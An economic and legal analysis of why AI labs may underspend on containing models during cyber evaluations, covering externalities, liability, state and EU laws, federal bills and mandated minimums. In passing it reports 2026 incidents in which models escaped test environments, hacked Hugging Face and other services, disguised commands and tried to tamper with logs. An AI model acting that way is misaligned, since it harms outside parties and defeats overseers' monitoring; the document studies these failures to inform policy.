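In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, the Council of Economic Advisers (2018) warned the US government that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity even when they act rationally. Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou had added external losses to the Gordon-Loeb model in 2015. They applied the 37% rule to the sum of the firm's own loss and everyone else's, and concluded that counting the external loss raises the best budget by at most 37% of that loss. For the lab above, that limit would be about $28 million, twice the actual gap.

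The external loss raises the ceiling on the budget by 37% of that loss, but the budget itself can rise by more. A lab whose own expected loss is $10 million should spend nothing if it considers only itself. If outsiders stand to lose another $1 million, the best budget becomes $0.95 million, or 95% of the external loss. The extension also assumes the external loss is known, although labs have little data on it, and it considers one firm at a time.

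### When one lab's security depends on another's

Firms can also underinvest because they depend on each other. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) describes two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. Each can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from the other airline.

In one numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening prevents an expected loss of 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway, so screening prevents an expected loss of only 180, which is less than it costs.

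Either both airlines screen or neither does. They pay 185 each if both screen and expect to lose 280 each if neither does, yet neither wants to be the first to screen. More generally, if p is the chance of a bomb in an airline's own bags, q the chance of receiving one, and L the loss, both outcomes are stable when the cost of screening lies between pL(1 − q) and pL.

The incentive weakens further in a computer network, because a virus can infect every machine, while a bomb explodes only once. When n − 1 other members are unprotected, protecting your own machine is worth:

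pL(1 − q)^(n − 1)

With the same numbers, protection is worth 180 with one unprotected neighbor, 146 with three and 77 with nine, and its value approaches zero as the network grows. Among ten airlines, by contrast, screening would still be worth about 181.

Labs that share a testing contractor could be exposed to each other's security failures. If a contractor ran four labs' models on connected machines, one lab could pay for strict controls on its own tests and still suffer from a break-in by another lab's model. The known failures at Irregular did not spread this way, but at AISI one lab's model picked up an access token that another lab's model had exposed. One lab's breach can also damage the reputation of other labs and bring new laws for all of them, which a careful lab can't prevent by itself.

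Differences between labs may reduce underspending. If screening cost one airline only 170, it would screen whatever the other did, and the other would then find it worthwhile to pay 185. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) shows when a change by some participants leads the rest to follow. If one large lab insists on strict controls at a shared contractor, that might therefore be enough to persuade the others to do the same.

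### Who checks the contractor?

Some protections need only one participant to do the work, while others fail if anyone neglects them. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, used a city's defenses to compare three cases. In the total effort case, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest link case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

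In Varian's model, when reliability depends on total effort or on the single highest effort ("best shot"), the participant who gains most per dollar does all the work and the others free ride. That participant ignores what the others gain, so total effort is too low, and the shortfall grows with the size of the group. When reliability depends on the lowest effort ("weakest link"), the participant who gains least per dollar sets the level, because nobody benefits from doing more than that participant. If all participants are alike, they can reach the level that is best for the group. If they differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds protection expensive, so reliability tends to fall.

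Inspecting a shared contractor is close to a "best shot" problem, in which the most thorough effort by any one lab protects them all. Anthropic's search of its own records, for example, ended up alerting OpenAI too. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $3 million and saves each of four labs $2 million in expected losses. It is worth $8 million to them together, but no lab would pay for it alone. If it saved each lab $4 million, any of them would be willing to pay for it alone, but each would prefer to wait for another to do it, and the tests would continue without an inspection in the meantime.

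Vulnerable software that several labs use raises both the best-shot and the weakest-link problem. Finding a flaw is a best-shot problem because one user can report it and the maker can repair it for everyone. OpenAI told JFrog in early July about a flaw in the package mirror software, which helped protect JFrog's other customers, possibly including rival labs. But each customer must install the repair, which creates a weakest-link problem where their systems are connected, because the slowest customer can leave the others exposed.

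Varian counted only losses to the participants. When a model breaks out of a test, outsiders lose too, so even four identical labs that cooperated perfectly would spend too little if they counted only their own losses.

### Damage larger than a firm can pay

The threat of lawsuits may not make labs spend enough, because a firm can't pay damages greater than its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a loss of only $30,000, and so may take too little care or take up an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

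Insurance may not help, because full coverage is a bad deal for such a person. Seven-tenths of the premium would cover the $70,000 that the person wouldn't have to pay even without insurance. And if the insurer can't see how careful its customers are, being insured gives them less reason to take care.

Consider a test with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to outsiders, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Even if it were legally liable for all the damage, a lab able to pay only $2.5 billion would count an expected loss of $25 million. With τ at $10 million, it would spend $9 million on containment. A contractor able to pay only $100 million would count an expected loss of $1 million and spend nothing.

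Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing. If courts required the full $23 million of spending, a lab that spent it would avoid all liability. With the exponential formula, meeting the standard is cheaper than ignoring it for any lab able to pay at least 37% of the damage. The lab with $2.5 billion can pay only 25%. It would still spend too little, because ignoring the standard would cost it only $19 million in containment and expected damages. The rule also works only if the court knows how much containment is enough.

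The largest labs could pay for most accidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around $1 trillion. But neither could easily pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, especially after the news had lowered its share price. The judgment-proof problem matters more for smaller labs and contractors, which may run equally dangerous tests with much less money.

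### Harm that victims can't trace

A lab also avoids paying for the harm it causes if victims don't know whom to blame. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from one who can't pay. Both have less reason to take care, because they expect to pay for only part of the harm. But a lack of money matters mainly in the largest accidents, while victims may be least likely to find out who caused small ones, because few people will pay for a long investigation of minor damage.

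Suppose security failures would cause an expected loss of $100 million, with $25 million falling on the lab and $75 million on other people. The law makes the lab pay for the harm to others, but only when victims can trace it to the lab. If they can trace only a third of it, the lab expects to lose $50 million instead of $100 million, so it spends $16 million on security instead of $23 million.

Tracing an AI agent can be difficult even for experts. Hugging Face at first didn't know whose model had attacked it. Fortune reported in mid-August that four other services the OpenAI models had hacked were still unnamed, so their customers couldn't tell whether the break-ins affected them. Kunreuther and Heal describe a similar problem after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, when investigators needed months of forensic work to identify the bag that held the bomb and where it had come from.

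The best evidence of an incident is usually in the lab's own logs, so a lab that expects to pay for every incident it discovers can save money by searching them less. Greater liability may therefore lead labs to improve containment but search less for containment failures.

### Competition for speed

Containment can delay a model, and a delay often costs the lab more than it costs society. If a two-week delay moves $150 million of sales from the lab to a rival, the rival gains what the lab loses, and customers still get a similar product. The lab still counts the lost sales as a cost of containment, which raises its own τ. If this raised τ from $10 million to $20 million, a lab that bore a quarter of the expected loss would stop spending when $80 million of that loss remained, instead of $40 million.

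*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes labs as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. This suggests that the people running the labs don't expect each lab to slow down enough by itself. But a company may also like rules that would slow its rivals, so the endorsements are weaker evidence than the employees' signatures.

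Whether labs could solve this with promises depends on how much they lose by showing restraint. In the airline example, a believable promise is enough when screening costs 185, because each airline wants to screen if the other does. If screening costs between 200 and 280, both airlines are better off when both screen than when neither does, but each does better by skipping it, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise is of little use unless someone can enforce it. Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" suggests that it sees the race this way.

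The pressure is probably weaker for evaluations than for training, because pausing a test causes little disruption. It is stronger when a release depends on the test result. For instance, Irregular's short deadlines leave little time to rebuild an environment that looks unsafe.

### Do labs already pay enough?

The 2026 failures give some reason to doubt that labs escape most of the loss. OpenAI alone bore an estimated 79% to 98% of the measurable cost. If the expected loss is $100 million and τ is $10 million, a lab bearing 79% of the loss would spend only $2.4 million too little, and the combined cost to everyone would be $0.3 million above the minimum.

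Damage to its reputation could increase the lab's share further. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in value would cost the owners $10 billion, more than 800 times the high estimate of what the known failures cost outsiders. Customers may leave and employees may resign. Lawmakers respond too. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of July, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*. A lab that wants to avoid strict laws has a reason to protect outsiders even if it owes them nothing.

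Labs have also acted without a court or regulator forcing them. OpenAI mentioned no legal order when it explained its two-week training pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called OpenAI's slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading lab delaying a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan, it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before it discovered its own incidents. At $25,000 a month each, those engineers would cost $45 million a year, although not all of their security work is containment.

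OpenAI's failure in July seems to have come from misjudging its own risk, not from ignoring other people's losses. It left the tests unmonitored because it considered frontier training runs and internal use of its models more dangerous. Monitoring the tests would have cost OpenAI far less than the incident did, so even a selfish lab that understood the risk would have paid for it. Making OpenAI pay more for harm to others would not necessarily have corrected that mistake.

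These are good arguments against assuming a large externality, but they depend on incidents like those of 2026. A lab's costs for searching records and pausing research don't grow in proportion to the damage to outsiders. If 99 incidents each cost the lab $100 million and outsiders $10 million, and one more costs the lab $1 billion and outsiders $10 billion, the lab bears 91% of the loss in a typical incident but only about half of the total. Because cyber losses have a heavy tail, the known cases could easily overstate the share that labs bear.

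A lab's reputation also suffers only from failures that people find out about, and it is a weak deterrent when several labs have similar failures and customers have no safer supplier. The pauses came after models had already broken into outside systems. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer questions about when its slowdown had begun. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Labs have slowed down voluntarily, but outsiders can't rely on them to do so before the next accident.

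### Spending too much

Fear of a scandal can also make a lab spend more than it should, because its competitors would gain part of what it lost when customers left. If the lab feared losing $400 million when the loss to everyone together was only $100 million, it would spend $37 million on containment instead of $23 million.

Overestimating the loss by a factor of four would raise the total cost to everyone by about $6 million, while underestimating it by the same factor would raise the total by $16 million. But the waste from overestimating could be much larger if the lab responded by cancelling useful tests.

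Labs don't receive the full benefit of those tests either, because most of the people who benefit don't pay the labs anything. The results help protect potential victims of a model's misuse, and can give defenders early warning of attacks that other models will soon be able to carry out.

Suppose a test is worth $20 million to the lab and another $30 million to the public. If the lab bears a quarter of the losses, the risk costs it $19 million, so it still runs the test, but with too little containment. The total cost of the risk is then $49 million, leaving a net benefit of about $1 million. If the lab had to pay for all the harm, the risk would cost it $33 million and it would cancel the test, even though the test would have a net benefit of $17 million with proper containment. A tax on the harm that ignored the public benefit would therefore stop a test worth running.

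The lab might then release the model without knowing how dangerous it was. The public benefit of testing is a reason to support more of it, but not to accept weaker containment. In this example, the best containment budget is $23 million whether the test is worth $50 million or $500 million, as long as containment doesn't make the results less useful.

### What evidence would settle the question?

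The most useful missing figure is the cost to outsiders. Researchers could ask the more than 100 organizations that OpenAI notified how many hours they spent and what they had to replace. If outsiders bore less than a quarter of the expected loss, including a reasonable allowance for rare disasters, the lab's underspending would do society little harm. If they bore most of it, the lab would need a strong concern for its reputation to spend enough.

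An auditor could also test whether a lab neglects harm to outsiders by comparing its spending on theft prevention and containment. Stolen model weights hurt the lab directly, while an escaped model may mainly hurt others. If another dollar would prevent only one dollar of loss when spent on theft prevention but four when spent on containment, the lab is probably neglecting harm to outsiders. If another dollar would prevent four dollars of loss in either area, poor judgment or a shortage of engineers would be a better explanation.

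Data on spending over time would help separate lasting incentives from reactions to bad publicity. If labs raised their security budgets before incidents and kept them high after news coverage faded, that would support the view that reputation is enough of an incentive. Comparing large labs with small contractors that run similar tests would show whether limited assets affect spending. Once labs sell shares to the public, researchers could also measure how share prices react to a containment failure, especially one that harms outsiders but costs the lab little to repair.

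## What do laws and proposed laws already require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models. Each law requires a lab to publish a plan for avoiding catastrophes and follow it, but none directly orders the lab to contain a model during a test. EU law requires more, but it may not apply to a model that the lab never releases.

### California's SB 53

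SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027.

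The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's plan, or "framework", must address. Two come close to containment: the protection of unreleased model weights, which is mainly a defense against theft, and catastrophic risk from a lab's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face was that kind of event, but it did far too little damage to qualify. All the known failures together cost outsiders an estimated $4 million to $12 million, or about 1% of the $1 billion threshold at most. A lab could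 therefore comply with SB 53 even if its framework did little to prevent break-ins of that size.

The developer must also obey its own framework, which makes its promises enforceable and gives it some reason to promise less. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a promise by running the July tests without monitors, because its policy required extra protection during development only for models rated Critical. A lab can also weaken a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

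The law mostly doesn't cover contractors. A company like Irregular that tests models without training large ones isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 places no duty on it. Giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as deployment, so the lab doesn't have to publish a safety report first.

### Which failures a lab must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

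The July incident could only be of the fourth kind. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands and tried to tamper with logs. SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to bring it out, but ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that the disguises were minor and that the logs its monitors read remained intact.

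Google probably had no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, let alone the public, about its model's break-ins, because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or enormous damage from them.

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, defined incidents more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the definition did not require actual harm, although it left out deception. Such a rule could make labs report escapes that happened to do little damage.

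Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. They could alert officials to weak containment before an accident, but only if the lab itself has looked for the weakness.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the act's framework requirements and definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's, so the act has much the same gap for internal tests. Its deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than California's, at 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office will have the power to write rules. If that power extends far enough, the office might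 be able to set more specific expectations for testing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that legislators dropped outside audits from the final version and reduced the fines.

Illinois kept the audits in its SB 315. The law also takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An auditor could check whether a barrier the lab promised exists, for example by trying to open a website from a test machine. But this kind of audit compares the lab with its own plan, so a lab with a vague plan will find it easier to pass.

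Short deadlines don't help if nobody is watching the test. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the 72 hours in Illinois begin when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Even if the law had covered the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the 72 hours would have begun about three months after the break-ins.

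### The EU AI Act and unreleased models

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model.

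Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models within five days, a death within 10 days, and other serious harm within 15 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, warned that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab that never puts a research model on the market can therefore argue that Article 55 never applied.

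One reasonable reply is that the duty to reduce risks from development would mean little if it began only at release. The European Commission also expects providers to manage systemic risk from the start of a model's main training run, which its 2025 guidelines treat as the start of the model's life. These are good arguments for applying the duty to an early version of a future product, but much weaker ones for applying it to a model that a lab trains separately and keeps to itself.

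Another argument rests on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide how courts read it. This recital exempts purely internal uses of a model only if they don't affect people's rights, and a break-in that exposes personal data could affect them. The Act's research exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental internet connection badly.

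The Act therefore probably covers tests of a model being prepared for release, but it is doubtful that the same applies to a pure research model. The distinction may matter less if a lab tests both kinds of model on the same machines, because it would have to secure those machines for the covered model anyway.

| Law | Takes effect | Duty during internal tests | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
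|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Follow the lab's own framework | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Follow the lab's own framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Follow the lab's own framework, with yearly audits | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
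| EU AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Reduce systemic risks, if the Act covers the model | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed any of its main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

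The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally joining. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), used California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The revised bill relies on independent organizations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards, so labs would still have a lot of freedom to design their test environments.

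Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could presumably ask how the developer had tested the model, but by then the riskiest tests might be over. A lab that never applied to release a model would not need approval.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to dealing with containment. One of its sponsors, Representative Sara Jacobs, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would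 work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Those tests could protect the public before a lab's employees start using a new model, but the lab may already have run its own hacking tests by then.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the act passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

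Other proposals are at an earlier stage. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*).

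The White House has acted faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. An auditor might inspect a lab's test environments if the lab agrees.

### Who could sue over the Hugging Face breach?

The New York and Illinois laws leave enforcement to the state, Wilson Sonsini notes, so Hugging Face can't sue under them. In California, only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. Hugging Face would have to rely on older, more general law.

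The most obvious law for Hugging Face to sue under is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims of hacking sue if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. Hugging Face almost certainly lost more than that, but it would have to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed its computers without permission. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack test machines. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target, but a model isn't a legal person, so a court would have to treat their choice as the company's. OpenAI could also point out that the statute rules out claims for negligent software design. The case would be much stronger against a lab that knew its model was attacking an outsider and let it continue.

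A negligence claim doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, that OpenAI failed to take that care, and that the failure caused a loss that the law compensates. OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet in late May, which helps to show that harm to outsiders was foreseeable.

American courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand to decide what counts as reasonable care. A precaution is reasonable if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm times its size, PL. This is close to the rule for setting a security budget, except that the court counts the harm to other people. Monitoring a large ExploitGym campaign might have cost about $270,000. If Hugging Face lost $5 million, leaving out the monitors was negligent if they would have lowered the chance of the breach by more than about five percentage points. If it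 lost only $500,000, the monitors would have had to lower that chance by more than 54 points. The case for negligence is stronger if the court also counts harm that others could foreseeably have suffered.

Causation is harder to prove. OpenAI could argue that its agents used flaws that even the software's maker didn't know about. Hugging Face could respond by citing OpenAI's finding that its current monitors would have raised an alarm before the break-in. However, US rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a company's later improvements to prove that it was negligent. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which probably made up most of Hugging Face's costs.

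Other victims would have similar problems. Owners of the private code that the agents downloaded could sue OpenAI, or sue Hugging Face for failing to protect the code, but in federal court they would need to show concrete harm. The companies that models hacked during Irregular's tests could sue the lab, Irregular or both. They would probably prefer to sue the lab because it has more money, and its contract with Irregular might then determine which of the two pays.

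Hugging Face hasn't sued so far. Since September, a public interest group has been seeking a court order that could force OpenAI to change its tests even if nobody received damages.

### Data protection, consumer protection and Australia

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, places the clearest duties on the organization that holds the data. If a model breaks into a company and exposes personal data, the company normally has to tell its regulator within 72 hours of finding out, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company may also be fined if its own security was poor.

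The lab's obligations are less clear. The GDPR's main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process the data, and a lab whose model accidentally takes a stranger's database made no such decision. But a regulator could argue that the lab chose to run the agent and kept the resulting records. The lab's position weakens once it knows that its logs contain personal data, because it must then decide whether to keep them.

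The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had asked about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can act against practices that cause substantial injury to consumers, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. It can also act against deception, such as a lab misleading customers about how securely it tests its models. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It normally seeks an order requiring the company to make specific changes, and can demand penalties if the company breaks the order.

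Australia is still reviewing what to require and may introduce a duty to report such incidents. In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI discovered the break-in.

### Fines and the spending gap

In the earlier example, a lab that bears a quarter of the expected loss saves about $6 million a year by spending $14 million too little on containment. It would still save money if it were certain to be fined $1 million, or even if California, New York and Illinois each fined it $1 million for the same failure.

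Fines for repeated violations could exceed what a lab saves by underspending, but the lab would need to expect seven maximum fines a year in California, or three in Illinois, where JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) puts the limit for later violations at $3 million. If the state caught only half of the violations, the lab would have to commit about twice as many for the fines to outweigh the savings. California's attorney general might argue that every unprotected test run is a separate violation, which could produce a very large fine, but SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations.

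A $1 million fine is tiny for the largest labs. OpenAI took in that much revenue about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue would be about $800 million for OpenAI, far more than the spending gap in the example. But the EU law, which has the largest fine, may not cover an unreleased research model.

Congress has considered larger penalties too. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to create a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply. One week of fines would exceed the $6 million that the lab in the example saves. By September 2025, the bill had only reached a Senate committee.

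SB 53 doesn't specify how much a lab must spend on containment, and neither do published summaries of the other state laws or the three main federal proposals. The dollar figures in these laws and proposals set other things, such as which companies are covered and how much damage counts as a catastrophe. Legal settlements sometimes do specify an amount of security spending. After a 2017 breach exposed the data of about 147 million people, the credit agency Equifax agreed to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years.

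## Should there be a mandated minimum?

Lawmakers could set a legal minimum for containment as a sum of money, a list of controls or a result that a lab has to demonstrate. A minimum may be needed because a lab left to itself may ignore much of the harm that an escaped model does to other people. But lawmakers could also make labs pay for that harm afterward and let them choose their own precautions, so a minimum is justified only if it works better than liability or adds something to it.

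### Liability or regulation?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) proposes four tests for choosing between the two approaches. Liability works better when private parties know more about the risk than the government does. Regulation works better when those parties couldn't pay for the harm they cause, or when their victims might not sue. The fourth test compares what each system costs to run.

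Labs know far more than any government about their own models and networks. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that society has to rely on labs to discover the risks because they hold so much of the expertise. A regulator would probably design a lab's network badly. But labs also overlook risks, as OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests showed. A public body that tests several labs' models, as AISI does, may notice a jump in hacking skill before a lab that sees only its own models does.

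Shavell modeled this kind of divided knowledge in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm that poses an average danger, so safer firms spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

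In an extended version of the model, part of the potential harm is the same for every firm, and only the regulator knows how large that part is. In Shavell's numerical example, firms can pay up to $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit if they cause harm. The regulator should require no care when the hidden part is zero, $70 of care from each firm when it is $10,000 (the average firms expect), and $81 when it is $20,000. For AI labs, the hidden part could be the capability of the newest models. A regulator can let labs design their own test environments and still raise the minimum when models are more capable than labs assumed.

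On the second test, ability to pay, liability suits the largest labs better than small contractors. Ramakrishnan adds that a lab facing ruinous damages might take bigger risks while the case is in court. If it would otherwise go bankrupt, another accident would cost it little more, and rushing out a new model might earn enough to save it.

Victims may well not sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said in August that the company would not sue "at this time" and called for changes to the law, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, consider it unsettled whether the federal computer-crime law would help victims. For a victim who lost $83,000, the median in US insurance claims, expert witnesses may cost more than the damages. Experts may also be hard to hire. Ramakrishnan points out that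 many independent specialists used to work for the labs, may still own shares in them, or need the labs' permission to test models.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must also inspect labs that never have an accident. But there are so few large labs that inspecting them is affordable. Thirty inspectors at $250,000 a year would cost $7.5 million, or $1.25 million for each of six labs. If a lab bears a quarter of a $100 million expected loss, correcting its underspending would save $16 million a year. Inspecting hundreds of small evaluators whose work carries little risk would be much harder to justify.

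In Shavell's model, it is usually best to combine regulation with liability and set a lower standard than regulation alone would need. In the main version of his example, firms could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and without liability the best standard is $86.12 of care. If firms can pay up to $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, because liability already makes most firms spend more than that. If firms can pay only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best standard stays at $86.12, and liability adds nothing. By this reasoning, small contractors need a stricter minimum than OpenAI does, even though they can least afford it.

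### Three kinds of minimum

A spending floor is easy to write into law, but a lab can meet it through accounting alone. It could count the firewall it bought to prevent theft, or the systems it uses to monitor customers. It could also charge itself the retail price for its own computing power. At the 70% margin reported for OpenAI, a lab could record $23 million of monitoring that cost it $6.9 million. Even a lab that spends the money honestly might buy stronger sandboxes when its weak point is a shared package mirror.

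A list of required controls avoids this problem by specifying what the lab has to build. But OpenAI would have met the requirements on many such lists in July, because it had network controls, security alerts and on-call staff in place when those safeguards failed.

Lists also go out of date, so a lab may have to keep paying for a control that newer models can defeat. Some items stay useful longer. For example, anyone can check within minutes whether a machine in an offline test can open a website, and that check would have caught Irregular's error.

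Lawmakers could instead require labs to pass a security test. A lab might have to show that its evaluation environment survives 5,000 attacks by a specified class of model, or that its staff can stop a staged escape within an hour. The lab could then use its better knowledge of its own systems to find the cheapest way to pass.

Passing the test means little if the attacker is weak. The lab could pick an older model, give it too little time or use a version that refuses to attack. Defining the class by size wouldn't help much, because OpenAI says the research model behind most of the July attack was comparable in scale to Sol, which was rated only High. A lab could also prepare its environment for the test and change it a week later. The hardest problem is that a new model may be more skilled than any model available to attack its environment beforehand.

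A regulator can make this kind of exam harder to cheat. It could choose the attacker and provide the network plans and source code, which would partly make up for the attacker's lack of skill. It could also hide ten working escape routes in a copy of the environment. If the attacker finds only three of the ten, its failure to find routes the regulator didn't plant is poor evidence that none exist. Repeating the exam without notice would discourage labs from weakening their defenses after passing.

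The best minimum would probably require everyone to pass a few simple checks that any tester can meet, such as disconnecting environments that are meant to be offline and naming the person responsible for stopping a run. Only those who test the strongest models with safeguards off would also have to show, before they start, that their systems can withstand an attack.

### When the regulator misjudges τ

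Even a crude spending floor can do more good than harm if labs bear only a small part of the loss. Suppose a lab bears a quarter of the loss, and a regulator believes τ is $10 million and sets the floor at $23 million, the best budget for an expected loss of $100 million. The table shows the results for different true values of τ. All figures are in millions of dollars a year, and each total is spending plus the remaining expected loss.

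| True τ | Lab's own budget | Total without the floor | Total with the floor | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 23 | 14 |
| 5 | 8 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 49 | 33 | 33 |
| 30 | 0 | 100 | 69 | 66 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 102 | 100 |

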